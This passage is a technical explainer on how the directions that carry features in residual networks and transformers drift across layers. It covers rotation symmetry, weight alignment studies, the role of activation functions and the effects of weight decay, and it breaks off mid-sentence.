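# Representation basis drift across layers in residual networks and transformers

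## What it means for layers to share a basis

A deep neural network transforms its input through a series of layers. In older designs, each layer replaced the vector of numbers it received with a new one. In a residual network, a design introduced for image recognition in 2015, each layer computes a vector and adds it to the one it received. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, is built on this idea. Researchers who study the inside of these networks often work with directions in the vector passed between layers, such as a direction that separates past-tense sentences from others. Representation basis drift is a change across layers in the direction that carries a given piece of information. A direction found at layer 10 has the same meaning at layer 12 if the drift between them is small, and a different meaning if it is large.

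### The running vector and its readouts

A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector for each token position. Call the vector that enters layer l h(l). Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, write the action of a layer as

h(l+1) = h(l) + F(h(l)),

where F, which differs from layer to layer, stands for everything the layer computes. (Through attention, F also draws on the vectors at other positions, which the notation leaves out.) The running vector is the residual stream, and F(h(l)) is the layer's write. Applying the rule again and again gives the final state as the token's starting vector, its embedding, plus the sum of all the writes. A last matrix, the unembedding, turns that final state into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

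A linear readout multiplies each coordinate of the state h by a weight and adds up the results, giving w·h, sometimes plus a constant. The parts of a transformer that take information from the stream first normalize the state and then compute such sums. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the states of one layer, also computes them. A feature's "direction" can mean two things. Its encoding direction is the vector that appears in the state when the feature is present, and is the one used to steer a model by adding a vector. Its readout direction is the w that returns the feature's value, and is the one a probe uses. The two coincide when all the features lie at right angles to one another, but otherwise they can differ.

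A layer's basis is the set of directions in which its information is encoded. Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, calls this a "frame" and notes that the choice of frame affects any measurement of what a given direction means but not the network's function. Two layers share a basis to the extent that readouts fitted at one return the same information at the other, which may hold for some features and not for others. Belrose and colleagues use "representational drift" to describe a network representing features differently at different layers. *Representation Drift in Continual Learning* (2026) uses nearly the same phrase for a different phenomenon, changes in a network's states as training continues.

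### What can change between two layers

Several things can happen to a state on its way through a layer, and a readout fitted before the layer responds differently to each.

| Change | State after the layer | What the old readout w returns |
|---|---|---|
| Shift of the mean | h + b, same b for every input | the old value plus a constant |
| Growth in length | c·h | the old value times c |
| Rotation | Rh | a different mixture of features |
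| Unequal stretching | Sh | a rescaled value along the axes of the stretch, a mixture elsewhere |
| New content | h + n | the old value, plus whatever part of n lies along w |
| Erasure | h minus one component | the old value without that component |

The first two changes, a shift in the mean and a change in scale, leave every encoding direction where it was. They can still make a probe fail when it is moved between layers without adjustment, because its threshold is now in the wrong place. Belrose and colleagues point out that a layer's writes may be far from zero on average, in which case the rest of the network may come to depend on their sum as a fixed offset. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) applies one shared readout to several layers. It normalizes the states first because the stream's magnitude grows with depth, and the readout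 would otherwise reflect depth instead of content. Both problems are easy to fix by subtracting each layer's mean and dividing by its scale.

A rotation, which here means any linear map that preserves all lengths and angles, including reflections, moves old information to new directions. Stretching by different amounts along different axes leaves those axes in place but tilts the vectors between them. For example, doubling the first of two coordinates moves a vector from 45 degrees to about 27. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) calls this reshaping "shear" and measures it as how much more a general linear map from one layer to the next explains than the best rotation does. In the two models it examines, the first layer shears the stream three to five times as much as any later layer.

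*Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* (2026) compares states under two prompts rather than at two layers, but its finer sequence of transformations can also be used to compare layers. It fits a shift of the mean, then a rotation with one overall scale, then a rotation with a separate scale for each axis, then a general linear map, then a small nonlinear network. Whatever remains is counted as residue. Each step gets credit only for what the earlier steps could not explain, so a change that two steps could describe equally well is credited to the earlier one. When a study assigns credit this way, the share of a layer's effect that it attributes to rotation can depend on the order of the steps.

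Adding new content or erasing old content does not change the directions of existing features, but both make the later state less similar to the earlier one. Layers can only add to the stream, so a layer erases a component by writing its negative. *Write Back the Δ* (2026) finds that neighbouring states in the stream are highly similar, yet the changes accumulate, and a deeper state mixes inherited content with whatever the layers in between have computed. We would therefore expect low similarity between distant layers even if no old feature had changed direction. However, if we define new content as everything that a rotation of the earlier state fails to reproduce, some of it may be old content that a layer has stretched.

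### A thirty-degree example

In a stream with only two coordinates, the first might represent "past tense" and the second "plural". The state (1, 0) would then belong to a token that is past tense and not plural.

Suppose the stream's state is (1, 0). A layer that rotates it by 30 degrees produces (0.866, 0.5). A layer that instead keeps the old state and adds 0.577 along the second axis produces (1, 0.577). The usual similarity measure, the cosine of the angle between the old and new vectors, is 0.866 in both cases.

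After the addition, the first axis still reads 1, but after the rotation it reads 0.866. The more serious problem is that the rotation mixes the plural feature into the past-tense readout. A token that is plural and not past tense moves from (0, 1) to (−0.5, 0.866), so the old past-tense readout returns −0.5 even though the feature does not apply. In general, for a token that starts at (a, b), it returns 0.866a − 0.5b. The information is intact, since the readout (0.866, 0.5) recovers a exactly, but someone who keeps using the old probe cannot tell this from its output.

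Length is a further clue, because the rotation keeps it at 1 while the addition raises it to 1.155. Oskin uses this clue on 12-layer language models. Over the last few layers, where the prediction forms, the stream's length grows by a factor of 1.74, which rotation alone cannot produce. By itself, the growth shows only that something besides rotation took place, since a layer can rotate and add in the same step.

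To rotate a representation, a residual layer must write the difference between the rotated vector and the original. Turning (1, 0) into (0.866, 0.5) requires writing (−0.134, 0.5), which removes a little of the old value and adds the new one. The same rotation of (0, 1) requires writing (−0.5, −0.134). The write must therefore depend on both features, with the right sign and size, for every input.

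A single input is not enough to tell which kind of change the addition was. If the layer adds 0.577 for every token, it has shifted the mean. If it adds 0.577 because attention moved information from an earlier word, it has added new content, which in a stream with hundreds of coordinates could have gone in an unused direction. The layer may instead add 0.577 times the past-tense value, so that (a, b) becomes (a, b + 0.577a). This copies old information onto a second axis and tilts the encoding direction for past tense by 30 degrees. The past-tense readout still works perfectly, but the plural readout now picks up tense as well.

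To distinguish such cases, Oskin approximates the layer's write as a matrix times the incoming state and splits that matrix into symmetric and antisymmetric parts. A purely symmetric matrix stretches the stream without rotating it as a whole, so any overall rotation comes from the antisymmetric part. The copying layer has equal amounts of both. For inputs spread evenly in all directions, the rotation that best maps its old states onto its new ones (the Procrustes fit) is about 16 degrees, even though the past-tense readout has not changed. A nonzero fitted rotation therefore does not mean that every probe has stopped working.

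### One rotation for the whole network

The orientation of the stream as a whole is arbitrary, because we can rotate every state by the same rotation Q and adjust the weights so that the predictions stay the same. Suppose we multiply every token embedding by Q, so that each initial state h becomes Qh. Normalization divides a state by its length, which rotation preserves, so the normalized state is also rotated by Q. If we multiply each matrix that takes information from the stream by the inverse of Q, the two rotations cancel, and the attention heads and neurons receive the same inputs as before. If we also multiply each matrix that writes to the stream by Q, the layer's output F(h) becomes QF(h). The new sum is Qh + QF(h) = Q(h + F(h)), which is the original sum rotated by Q. The same argument applies at every following layer, and the inverse of Q in the unembedding removes the rotation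 at the end.

Grishina, Gorbunov and Rakhuba (2025), in *ProcrustesGPT*, use this freedom to find orientations in which a model's weights compress well. The argument is exact when normalization only divides by length. A common variant, LayerNorm, also subtracts the average of the coordinates and rescales each one separately. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) shows how to move these extra steps into the neighbouring weight matrices, which restores the symmetry. *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) checks the cancellation numerically and finds agreement to about 14 decimal places. It also confirms that a rotation without the compensating change in the weights alters the function.

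Oskin uses the physics term "gauge" for such a choice, which must be made but does not affect the finished function. However, *ARO* (2026), a paper on training algorithms, notes that equivalent settings of the weights can have very different training dynamics. Training may therefore still favour particular axes and produce what the literature calls a privileged basis.

This freedom covers a single rotation of the entire stream, not a separate rotation at each layer. Suppose we want the states before a layer rotated by Q1 and the states after it rotated by Q2. The old state h arrives as Q1h and would have to leave as Q2h, but the skip connection that carries it past the layer has no weights and passes it on unchanged. When Grishina and colleagues give each layer its own rotation, they therefore have to add a matrix to the skip connection that undoes the first rotation and applies the second.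 An ordinary transformer has no such matrix, so if its basis rotates across a layer, that layer's own write must have produced the rotation, as in the example above.

Basis drift is a real property of a network, rather than an artefact of how the network is written down, because global rotations preserve the angles between directions at different layers. A global rotation can send the past-tense feature at layer 10 to any direction, so its absolute direction is meaningless, but the angle between it and the corresponding direction at layer 12 stays the same.

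Oskin also trained small models with a fixed rotation inserted into the stream at one depth, in effect supplying the missing matrix. Twenty-five runs with thirteen different rotations reached about the quality of ordinary models, so the weights on either side can adapt to whichever rotation is present during training. But adding such a rotation to an already trained model turned the final state 83 degrees away from the direction that the unembedding was trained to decode.

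### Models trained from different seeds

Two networks trained from different random seeds have no skip connection between them, and nothing else in the architecture aligns their bases. One would therefore expect the bases to be unrelated, even if the networks had learned the same features.

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026), a preprint, reports that the internal states of nine Pythia-70m language models differing only in their seeds are roughly rotations of one another. It reports a similar result for a toy transformer with 104,000 parameters trained to match brackets. McCann trained a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a state as a sum of a few feature directions, on the first Pythia model and applied it to the others. At most depths, its reconstructions were worse than guessing the average state. After a Procrustes fit between the first model and the model being tested, it recovered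 85 to 99 percent of the variance. The fitted rotations were about as far from no rotation as random ones are, with an average distance of 31.99 compared with a theoretical 32.00 for a random rotation in 512 dimensions.

The rotation accounts for only part of the difference. When McCann compared how strongly individual features responded to the same text in two Pythia models, fitting the rotation raised the average correlation from near zero to between 0.25 and 0.44, well short of a match.

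The claim that the rotation is *uniformly* random deserves more caution. Almost every rotation in 512 dimensions lies at a distance of about 32 from the identity, so that figure shows little except that the rotation is not close to the identity. McCann therefore also compared the rotations' eigenvalues with those of random ones and got p-values of about 1.000 in all 56 comparisons. P-values from a well-calibrated test would scatter between 0 and 1. The test assumes that the eigenvalues are independent draws, but those of a random rotation are more evenly spaced than independent draws would be, so the near-perfect p-values are a poor measure of how strong the confirmation is. This is one of the two results for which McCann most invites scrutiny in his 2026 post, *Features of SAEs are universal*.

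Dictionaries that McCann trained separately on each Pythia model had closely matching feature directions before any rotation, with an average best cosine above 0.9 at intermediate layers. This fits badly with the other findings, because if the bases differed by a random rotation, the best match for a typical direction should have a cosine below 0.2. McCann takes the match to show that this standard measure misses the rotation, but that does not explain the match. The directions could match because the dictionaries began training from the same initial directions and did not move far from them.

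Oskin compared models from different seeds without using dictionaries. He aligned two 12-layer models by their final readouts, then measured the angles between the directions each used for its intermediate concepts. The angles averaged 89.7 degrees, compared with 91.4 for random orientations and a noise floor of about 20 degrees within a single model. I put more weight on the agreement between the two studies than on the exact distribution of the rotations, though both used small models, with roughly 70 and 125 million parameters, and McCann says nobody has yet run his test on models with ten billion or more.

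## Why residual connections favour a shared basis

### What a rotation costs

A residual block whose weights are all zero adds nothing to the state, so h(l+1) = h(l) and every direction keeps its meaning. A layer without a skip connection outputs zero when its weights are zero, and it has to learn the identity matrix to pass its input on unchanged.

A block that rotates the basis by R must instead write the difference between the rotated state and the original, as in the thirty-degree example:

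F(h) = Rh − h = (R − I)h.

To rotate a residual vector h by an angle θ, a block must write a vector 2 sin(θ/2) times as long as h. This ratio is 0.52 for 30 degrees and 1.41 for a right angle. A random rotation in hundreds of dimensions turns nearly every vector almost perpendicular to its original direction, so a block that rotated the stream this way would need writes about 1.4 times as long as the stream vector at every token.

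In the usual transformer design, normalization adds a further difficulty because it removes the state's length before a block receives it. The required write (R − I)h grows in proportion to the length of h, but the actual write depends only on the direction of h. If two states point the same way but differ in length, the same write turns the shorter one further, so a block cannot rotate both by the same angle.

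Small writes also limit how much the direction of the whole state can change. A write one tenth as long as the state turns it by at most 5.7 degrees. This limit does not guarantee that a probe will keep working, because a single feature may account for only a small part of the state. A write of that size could erase a weak feature and rewrite it along a different axis while barely changing the full state.

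### The same argument backwards

The skip connection also affects how the layers learn. Training adjusts each weight according to the gradient, the rate at which the loss L changes with that weight. To compute it, the training program passes an error signal back through the network. Let g(l) be the derivative of the loss with respect to the state h(l), and let J(l) be the derivative of the block's write with respect to its input. The chain rule gives

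g(l) = g(l+1)(I + J(l)) = g(l+1) + g(l+1)J(l).

The identity matrix comes from the skip connection. When J(l) is small, neighbouring layers receive nearly the same error signal. Without the skip connection, only g(l+1)J(l) remains, and a single layer can change the signal completely.

In a block that computes act(Wh), where act is an activation function applied to each coordinate, one training example contributes a rank-one matrix to the gradient for W. Its rows are multiples of the input h(l), and its columns are multiples of the error signal g(l+1), scaled at each coordinate by the slope of the activation. Neighbouring layers have similar inputs and error signals, so we expect training to push their weights in similar directions. The slopes may differ more, because a different set of neurons may be active in each layer.

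### Weight alignment in 16-layer networks

Jeong, Paeng and Suh (2026), in *Why Geometric Continuity Emerges in Deep Neural Networks*, tested whether this pressure affects trained weights. Their main networks have 16 layers and a stream of 256 coordinates, and classify handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Each layer computes h + act(Wh), where W is a single square matrix and act is usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. They removed the skip connection, the activation or both, and trained each version from three random seeds.

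Jeong and colleagues call their measure geometric continuity and base it on the singular value decomposition. Every matrix W has a unit input direction v1 that it amplifies most, and it maps v1 to a multiple of a unit output direction u1. They take the absolute value of the cosine between the v1 directions of two neighbouring layers, since v1 and −v1 describe the same matrix equally well, and average it over the 15 pairs. Unrelated directions in 256 dimensions would score about 0.05.

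| Network | Test accuracy | Continuity of the summed gradients | Continuity of the final weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip connections and ReLU | 97.6% | 0.961 | 0.959 |
| Skip connections, no activation | 90.9% | 0.851 | 0.257 |
| ReLU, no skip connections | 72.7% | 0.106 | 0.360 |
| Neither | 70.6% | 0.050 | 0.041 |
| Skip connections and a nonlinearity that commutes with rotation | 95.7% | 0.480 | 0.435 |
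| Skip connections and LayerNorm, no activation | 92.4% | 0.733 | 0.665 |

High continuity required both skip connections and a suitable nonlinearity. A network with the smoother GELU activation and no skip connections reached 93.9 percent accuracy but a continuity of only 0.225. The ReLU networks without skip connections also had low continuity, though poor training alone might explain their score.

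The timing fits the idea that gradients align the weights. In the full network, the gradients already score 0.95 on the first backward pass, while the weights start at 0.04 and climb to 0.96 during training.

The 0.95 bears more directly on the inputs of neighbouring layers than on their error signals, though Jeong and colleagues take it as confirmation that the error signals are similar. The gradient's v1 is a combination of the states h(l), while the error signal appears in its u1. At the end of training, the u1 directions of the gradients score 0.035 in the ReLU networks, no better than chance, and 0.94 in the residual networks without an activation, where no slopes multiply the error signal. The derivation therefore seems right about the error signals, but the ReLU slopes appear to mask this similarity in the weight gradients at any one training step. Summing the gradients over training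 partly recovers it, giving a u1 continuity of 0.71.

The 0.959 score also describes only one direction out of 256. The second-strongest input directions score about 0.20, and the average over all directions, weighted by squared strength, is 0.249. The shared leading direction may partly reflect a shared mean, because ReLU blocks can only add nonnegative numbers to the stream. This probably isn't the full explanation, because networks with tanh activations, which can output negative numbers as easily as positive ones, still score 0.846.

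### Why linear layers drift

In the networks with skip connections and no activation function, the summed gradients are well aligned (0.851) but the weights are not (0.257), so some step between the gradients and the weights removes the alignment.

Each of these layers multiplies the state by a matrix T(l) = I + W(l). We can rotate the state after each layer by any rotation M(l) if we replace T(l) with M(l) T(l) M(l−1)⁻¹. In the product of all the layers, each inverse cancels the previous layer's rotation, so the output is exactly the same as long as we don't rotate the network's first and last states. An ordinary skip connection carries the state h forward without rotating it, but a linear layer can still apply a rotation R because its weights can produce (R − I)h exactly.

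Many different weight settings therefore compute the same function. If M(l) can be any invertible matrix, these settings form a family with 15 × 256², or about 980,000, dimensions. The loss is constant across this family, so the gradient has no component along it and nothing pulls the weights back once they have moved.

Jeong and colleagues trained with Adam, a standard optimizer that divides each coordinate of the gradient by its recent typical size. Suppose the gradient is (2, 1) and the flat direction is (1, −2), which is perpendicular to it. Adam turns the gradient into roughly (1, 1), which has a component along the flat direction. In the linear networks, such components made up 38 to 86 percent of the update's length. As they accumulate, each layer's basis drifts separately.

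To observe this, the team started a linear network from very small weights so that the first updates would dominate. Its continuity reached 0.99 after one epoch (one pass through the training data) and fell to about 0.19 by epoch 15. By then the layers' leading directions had turned 83 to 90 degrees from their directions after the first epoch. In a ReLU network they turned together by 15 to 31 degrees, so continuity stayed near 0.95. The linear network's accuracy dropped from 92 to 61 percent as its continuity fell. Accuracy later recovered, but continuity did not.

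An intervention supports the causal claim. When the team removed the flat component from every update, continuity stayed between 0.83 and 0.93 while it fell to 0.16 in an untreated network. Removing only 70 percent of the component, with a slightly broader version of the procedure, delayed the collapse from epoch 14 to epoch 26. Even with full removal, continuity declined slowly to 0.53 by epoch 50, for reasons the team could not identify. All of these runs used a single seed.

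### How an activation holds the layers together

With ReLU in the block, a layer can no longer add the term (R − I)h needed to rotate its input h by R. The block's output ReLU(Wh) has no negative entries, while (R − I)h changes sign whenever h does, so no choice of W makes the two equal for all inputs unless R = I.

The layer's existing contribution to the residual stream would also have to rotate with the basis, but ReLU does not commute with rotation. ReLU maps (1, −1) to (1, 0), which a quarter turn then takes to (0, 1). Rotating first gives (1, 1), which ReLU leaves unchanged. Only reordering the coordinates or rescaling them by positive factors gives the same result whether done before or after ReLU. The skip connection forces any such rescaling to be the same at every layer, so one layer's basis cannot gradually rotate relative to the next without changing the network's output. Such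 a rotation raises the loss, and training reverses it.

Jeong and colleagues checked this by inserting rotations into trained networks. In the linear network, with compensating changes at the two ends, rotations of up to 2 radians (about 115 degrees) reduced continuity from 0.17 to 0.05 and left accuracy unchanged at 91.5 percent. In the ReLU network, rotations of up to 1 radian cut accuracy from 97.6 to 50.2 percent, and rotations of up to 2 radians cut it to 10.3 percent, about chance for ten digits.

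They also measured how far each activation is from commuting with random rotations. Across 12 residual networks with nonlinear activations and no normalization, this error had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the continuity of the weights. The cleanest comparison is within the LeakyReLU family, whose activations multiply negative inputs by a fixed fraction instead of setting them to zero. All of these activations commute with the same reorderings and rescalings, but continuity was 0.194 with a fraction of 0.7 and 0.911 with a fraction of 0.1. Better training is an unlikely explanation, because accuracy hardly differed (96.5 and 97.0 percent).

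The result for the nonlinearity that commutes with rotation, which changes only a vector's length, is harder to interpret. Its continuity of 0.435 is less than half that of ReLU, and Jeong and colleagues conclude that nonlinearity alone is not enough. But the weights in that network kept nearly all the alignment of their summed gradients, which was only 0.480, so drift along flat directions does not explain the low score. This is consistent with the algebra, since a block that can only rescale Wh cannot in general produce the extra (R − I)h either. Almost any nonlinearity in the block seems to prevent free drift, and activations that act on each coordinate separately also make the gradients more coherent.

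Fixed linear operations did not help, because the layers still multiply together into one linear map. Scaling each coordinate by its own constant gave 0.163, and a fixed reordering gave 0.138. LayerNorm helped even without an activation function, and it spread the alignment over more directions. Its weighted average over all directions was 0.315, compared with 0.249 for ReLU.

### Transformers, matrix by matrix

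In the small networks, ReLU acts directly on what enters the stream, which ties the basis to particular coordinate axes. In a transformer, the activations act on neurons with a matrix on either side, so the entire stream can still be rotated freely, as described earlier. Residual connections still make it harder to rotate one layer relative to its neighbours.

A transformer layer also contains several matrices. In attention, the matrices Q and K determine which earlier tokens a token draws on, V extracts the content to move, and O writes it to the stream. The other half of the layer is a small feed-forward network, or MLP. In Llama-style models it computes

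Down(SiLU(Gate·x) × Up·x),

where SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU and the multiplication is coordinate by coordinate. For the five matrices that take input from the stream, the relevant direction is v1. For O and Down, which write to it, it is u1. Jeong and colleagues measured both in an 8-layer model of about 34 million parameters, which they trained on Wikipedia text, and in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B.

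| Matrix | Side facing the stream | Small model | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q | input | 0.405 | 0.82 |
| K | input | 0.627 | 0.77 |
| V | input | 0.209 | 0.13 |
| Gate | input | 0.662 | 0.80 |
| Up | input | 0.225 | 0.61 |
| O | output | 0.129 | 0.89 |
| Down | output | 0.554 | 0.70 |

Chance alignment is about 0.05 in the small model and 0.0125 in Llama. In Llama, all the matrices except V are strongly aligned on the side that connects to the residual stream. On the other side, most are near chance, though Gate is a partial exception at 0.57.

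Removing the SiLU from the small model lowered Gate's continuity from 0.662 to 0.366 but raised Up's from 0.225 to 0.359, so the loss of alignment is specific to Gate. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose only from 41.9 to 43.2, so Gate's alignment can weaken a good deal without much harm to the predictions. Each of these ablations used one seed.

V is the only matrix with no nonlinearity applied directly to its output. When the team added a SiLU there in three seeds, continuity rose from 0.04 to 0.47 on V's output side and from 0.20 to 0.33 on its input side, with no clear change in perplexity. V and O act in sequence, so inserting an invertible matrix and its inverse between them leaves the layer's function unchanged. Low continuity in V therefore does not show that each layer reads its values from the stream in a new basis. In Llama, the product of V and O has a continuity of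 0.80 on its output side but only moderate structure on its input side.

The transformer evidence is weakest for the skip connection itself. Without the skip connection, every matrix scored near chance, but the model had also failed to train, with a perplexity of 1,700. The small digit networks are better evidence, as is earlier work on image classifiers, in which a related alignment of the blocks disappears without skip connections.

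Four of five other language models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, show the same pattern as Llama. The exception is Google's Gemma-3-12B, where O and Down show little of it. In a separate comparison of individual attention heads, Qwen2.5-1.5B is also an outlier, with scores of 0.20 for Q and 0.14 for K.

### Aligned weights are not aligned activations

All of these scores compare weights, but whether a probe can be moved between layers depends on activations, which the scores don't measure. For example, suppose that layer 10 responds most strongly to past tense, along (1, 0), and layer 11 responds most strongly to plural, along (0, 1). Their v1 directions are perpendicular, so continuity is zero, even though neither feature has moved. Conversely, two layers could respond most strongly to the same axis even though a layer between them had replaced what that axis encodes.

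Low continuity may mean little, because a weight matrix is the sum of its random starting value and all its updates, and alignment becomes visible only when the updates are large enough. For one of the digit networks, Jeong and colleagues changed Adam's settings to keep the updates small. The network reached 96.8 percent accuracy with a continuity of 0.047, which is chance level. With the same settings but much smaller starting weights, continuity was 0.958, though accuracy fell to 88.5 percent.

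High continuity between adjacent layers does not guarantee that distant layers share a basis. A cosine of 0.80 is an angle of about 37 degrees, and such angles can add up over a few layers. In Llama, the leading directions of most matrices trace smooth curves through the 32 layers, but the directions in distant layers could still differ greatly.

*Tracing Representation Progression* compares states directly by taking the cosine between a token's or image patch's states at two layers. In common transformers, these cosines are positive and increase as the layers get closer. This is consistent with the stream changing gradually, but as the thirty-degree example showed, a small rotation and a small addition can produce the same cosine.

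### GELU and SwiGLU models

*Common Origins, Divergent Destinations*, a paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, seems to contradict the Llama result. It follows six language models from four families through training. In all six, the MLPs of neighbouring layers align early, starting at the output end and spreading toward the input. Pythia and BLOOM, whose MLPs use GELU, keep this alignment in their weights, while OLMo-2 and TinyLlama, which use SwiGLU (the gated MLP with SiLU given above), gradually lose it. Llama-3.1-8B also uses SwiGLU, yet its finished weights score 0.80 for Gate and 0.70 for Down.

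The two studies may be measuring different things. Jeong and colleagues compare each layer's Gate matrix with the next layer's, and do the same for Down. *Common Origins, Divergent Destinations* refers to the "dominant MLP transformation directions" of adjacent layers. If that means the strongest direction of the MLP as a whole, that direction depends on several matrices and may not match the leading direction of any one of them.

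The same model can appear to share a basis across layers under one measure but not under another. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) measures the overlap between the 64 strongest output directions of one block and the 64 strongest input directions of the next. For Llama-3.1-8B the overlap is 0.019, only 1.2 times what chance would give. This is compatible with Gate's 0.80, because two layers can take input from the same directions even if the first writes its output to different ones. In the digit networks with tanh, input directions also match from layer to layer at 0.846, while the match between one layer's output direction and the next layer's input direction is 0.151.

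*Transformer Alignment in Large Language Models* (2024) instead examines the leading singular vectors of each block's Jacobian, which describes how the block responds to small changes in its input. It reports that these vectors align during training in 38 models, including Llama 2 and Llama 3 models. SwiGLU therefore does not rule out alignment in how blocks respond to their input, whether or not their weights align.

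Timing could also explain some of the disagreement. Llama's 0.80 comes from a finished model, and the score may have been higher earlier in training. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) also finds a little alignment between neighbouring layers' singular vectors soon after training begins, which then becomes more diffuse. Its networks include an LSTM, an older recurrent design, so the fading may not be limited to SwiGLU. The model families also differ in their training data and in where they normalize, which could affect the scores. Weight decay may matter too, since *A preference for local interaction between layers emerges during training* (2026) links it to the alignment of some neighbouring layers.

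Applying Jeong and colleagues' measure to successive checkpoints of OLMo-2 and Pythia would be a direct test. Until then, early alignment looks better established than the claim that the activation function determines whether that alignment lasts. Neither result shows that the basis of the residual stream drifts more in SwiGLU models.

### Other kinds of residual connection

Some recent language models no longer use the plain skip connection. In *DEPTHBENCH*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models with ten different designs on the same data. Most of the models had about 400 million parameters. They note that Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 have adopted related designs.

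Hyper-connections (HC) keep several parallel copies of the stream, four in these experiments, and mix them with learned weights at every layer. Full attention residuals (AttnRes) give each layer a weighted average of the embedding and all earlier writes, with weights that depend on the token. In both designs, a layer's input is no longer the plain sum of the embedding and all earlier writes.

Wang and colleagues measured the angle between the states at different depths. In the ordinary design and four others that change only the normalization or scaling, the states become broadly similar across depth. In HC and AttnRes, the angles are larger and change irregularly from layer to layer. In a variant that saves earlier outputs in blocks, the states change smoothly within each block and sharply at the boundaries. The comparison used one learning rate for all the models, which matters because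 the learning rate also affects the states considerably.

These larger angles can arise without features changing direction. Both designs mix whole vectors, weighting each by a single number, and neither adds a matrix that rotates the coordinates within a vector. If AttnRes gives less weight to an early write, a past-tense component in that write becomes weaker but keeps its direction. In HC, a layer might swap two of the four streams. Wang and colleagues join the streams end to end before measuring the angle, so the swap can produce a large angle. A probe fitted to the joined vector would then fail, but a probe fitted to the sum of the streams would return the same value as before.

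They also exchanged pairs of layers in 32-layer models. If two layers used very different bases, each would receive inputs it could not use after the exchange, and the model's predictions should get worse. Among pairs in the last three quarters of the ordinary model, only about 8 percent of exchanges changed the loss by more than 15 percent, compared with about 46 percent for AttnRes and 35 percent for HC. We would expect the ordinary model to tolerate exchanges if its later layers share a basis, but it would also tolerate them if those layers write very little. The sensitivity of the other two models is weaker evidence of drift, because layers that do more specialized work are also harder to exchange.

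A constrained version of HC, called mHC, is closer to a single stream than HC is. Its mixing weights are nonnegative, and the weights entering each stream sum to approximately one, as do those leaving it. This keeps training stable, but repeated mixing also pulls the streams toward their average. Wang and colleagues estimate that the combined mixing across all layers preserves the equivalent of 1.4 to 1.7 independent streams out of four, compared with 2.5 to 2.8 in HC. Old content in mHC therefore has nearly the same form in every stream, so a readout for it should transfer between streams more easily than in HC.

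## What weight decay adds, and what it does not

Weight decay is a training rule that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. With plain gradient descent, a weight matrix W changes by

W ← (1 − ηλ)W − η∇L,

where η is the learning rate, λ sets the strength of the decay and ∇L is the gradient of the loss. Adding a penalty of (λ/2)‖W‖² to the loss gives the same rule, where ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared weights. Smaller weights generally produce smaller writes, and small writes leave less room for directions to change. Weight decay might therefore help the layers of a residual network keep a shared basis.

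### From a penalty on weights to a penalty on rotation

To rotate the residual stream h by R, a block must add (R − I)h to it. If the rotation does not reduce the loss, the gradient does not maintain the weights that produce it, and weight decay gradually removes them. The rotation can survive if it reduces the loss by more than those weights add to the penalty.

This argument depends on the skip connection. Without one, a linear layer needs the weight matrix I to preserve its input and the matrix R to rotate it. Both have the same sum of squared weights, so weight decay does not favour either. With a skip connection, the layer preserves its input when its weights are all zero. To rotate the input it needs the weights R − I, whose sum of squares is ‖R − I‖², so weight decay favours preserving the input.

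The difference matters for the drift in linear residual networks described earlier. Rotating the states before a layer by N and the states after it by M turns the layer's matrix T = I + W into MTN⁻¹. With the neighbouring layers adjusted to match, the loss stays the same, but the penalty on the layer's weights becomes

‖MTN⁻¹ − I‖² = ‖T‖² + d − 2 tr(MTN⁻¹),

where d is the number of coordinates and tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. Only the last term depends on the rotations. When T is close to the identity, the penalty is smallest if M and N are nearly equal, so decay pulls neighbouring layers toward the same basis. Without the skip connection, the penalty would be ‖MTN⁻¹‖² = ‖T‖², whatever the rotations.

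However, the penalty applies to all writes, including those that add new content without changing the old features. It is also smaller for some changes of direction than for others. In the thirty-degree example, the squared weights of the write matrix sum to 0.54 for the rotation, but only 0.33 for copying part of the past-tense value onto the plural axis.

### One large turn or twelve small ones

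Whether weight decay also spreads a needed change over many layers, so that neighbouring layers always have nearly the same basis, depends on how many matrices each block multiplies together. Penalizing squared weights seems to favour spreading, because twelve writes of one twelfth the size have a much smaller sum of squares than a single full-size write.

As this report's own illustration, suppose the task requires rotating one plane in the stream by 90 degrees. One layer could do the whole rotation, or twelve layers could each turn the plane by 7.5 degrees. To turn the plane by an angle θ, a block needs a write matrix with two singular values, both equal to s = 2 sin(θ/2).

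If each block has a single matrix, its squared weights sum to 2s², or 8 sin²(θ/2). This sum is 4 for the large turn and 0.034 for each small turn, or about 0.41 for all twelve small turns. Spreading the rotation therefore reduces the penalty by 90 percent.

Transformer blocks have at least two matrices in a row, such as V and O in attention. To produce a singular value s, the first matrix can scale by a and the second by b, with ab = s. The penalty a² + b² is smallest when a and b both equal √s, which makes it 2s. The penalty for a turn is then 4s, or 8 sin(θ/2), which is 5.66 for the large turn and 0.52 for each small one. The twelve small turns together have a penalty of 6.28, 11 percent more than the single turn. Their total is larger because the penalty is proportional to the chord each turn spans on a circle, and the twelve short chords nearly follow the arc, which is longer than the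 single chord between its ends.

| Matrices in sequence per block | One 90° turn | Two 45° turns | Twelve 7.5° turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 4.00 | 2.34 | 0.41 |
| Two | 5.66 | 6.12 | 6.28 |
| Three | 7.56 | 10.04 | 18.55 |

With a ReLU between the two matrices and no biases, the block needs separate neurons for positive and negative values, which doubles every figure in the second row but doesn't change the comparison. The third row is only weak evidence about Llama-style MLPs, because they multiply the outputs of two of their three matrices coordinate by coordinate instead of applying all three in sequence.

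So when each block has two matrices, a squared-weight penalty does not favour spreading a rotation evenly across layers. Training may still spread it for other reasons, such as neighbouring layers receiving similar gradients.

### Theories of smooth and abrupt paths

Jacot and Kaiser (2024), in *Hamiltonian Mechanics of Feature Learning*, study an explicit squared-weight penalty in networks with infinitely many layers and one weight matrix at each depth. Depth p runs from 0 at the input to 1 at the output, and the state changes according to

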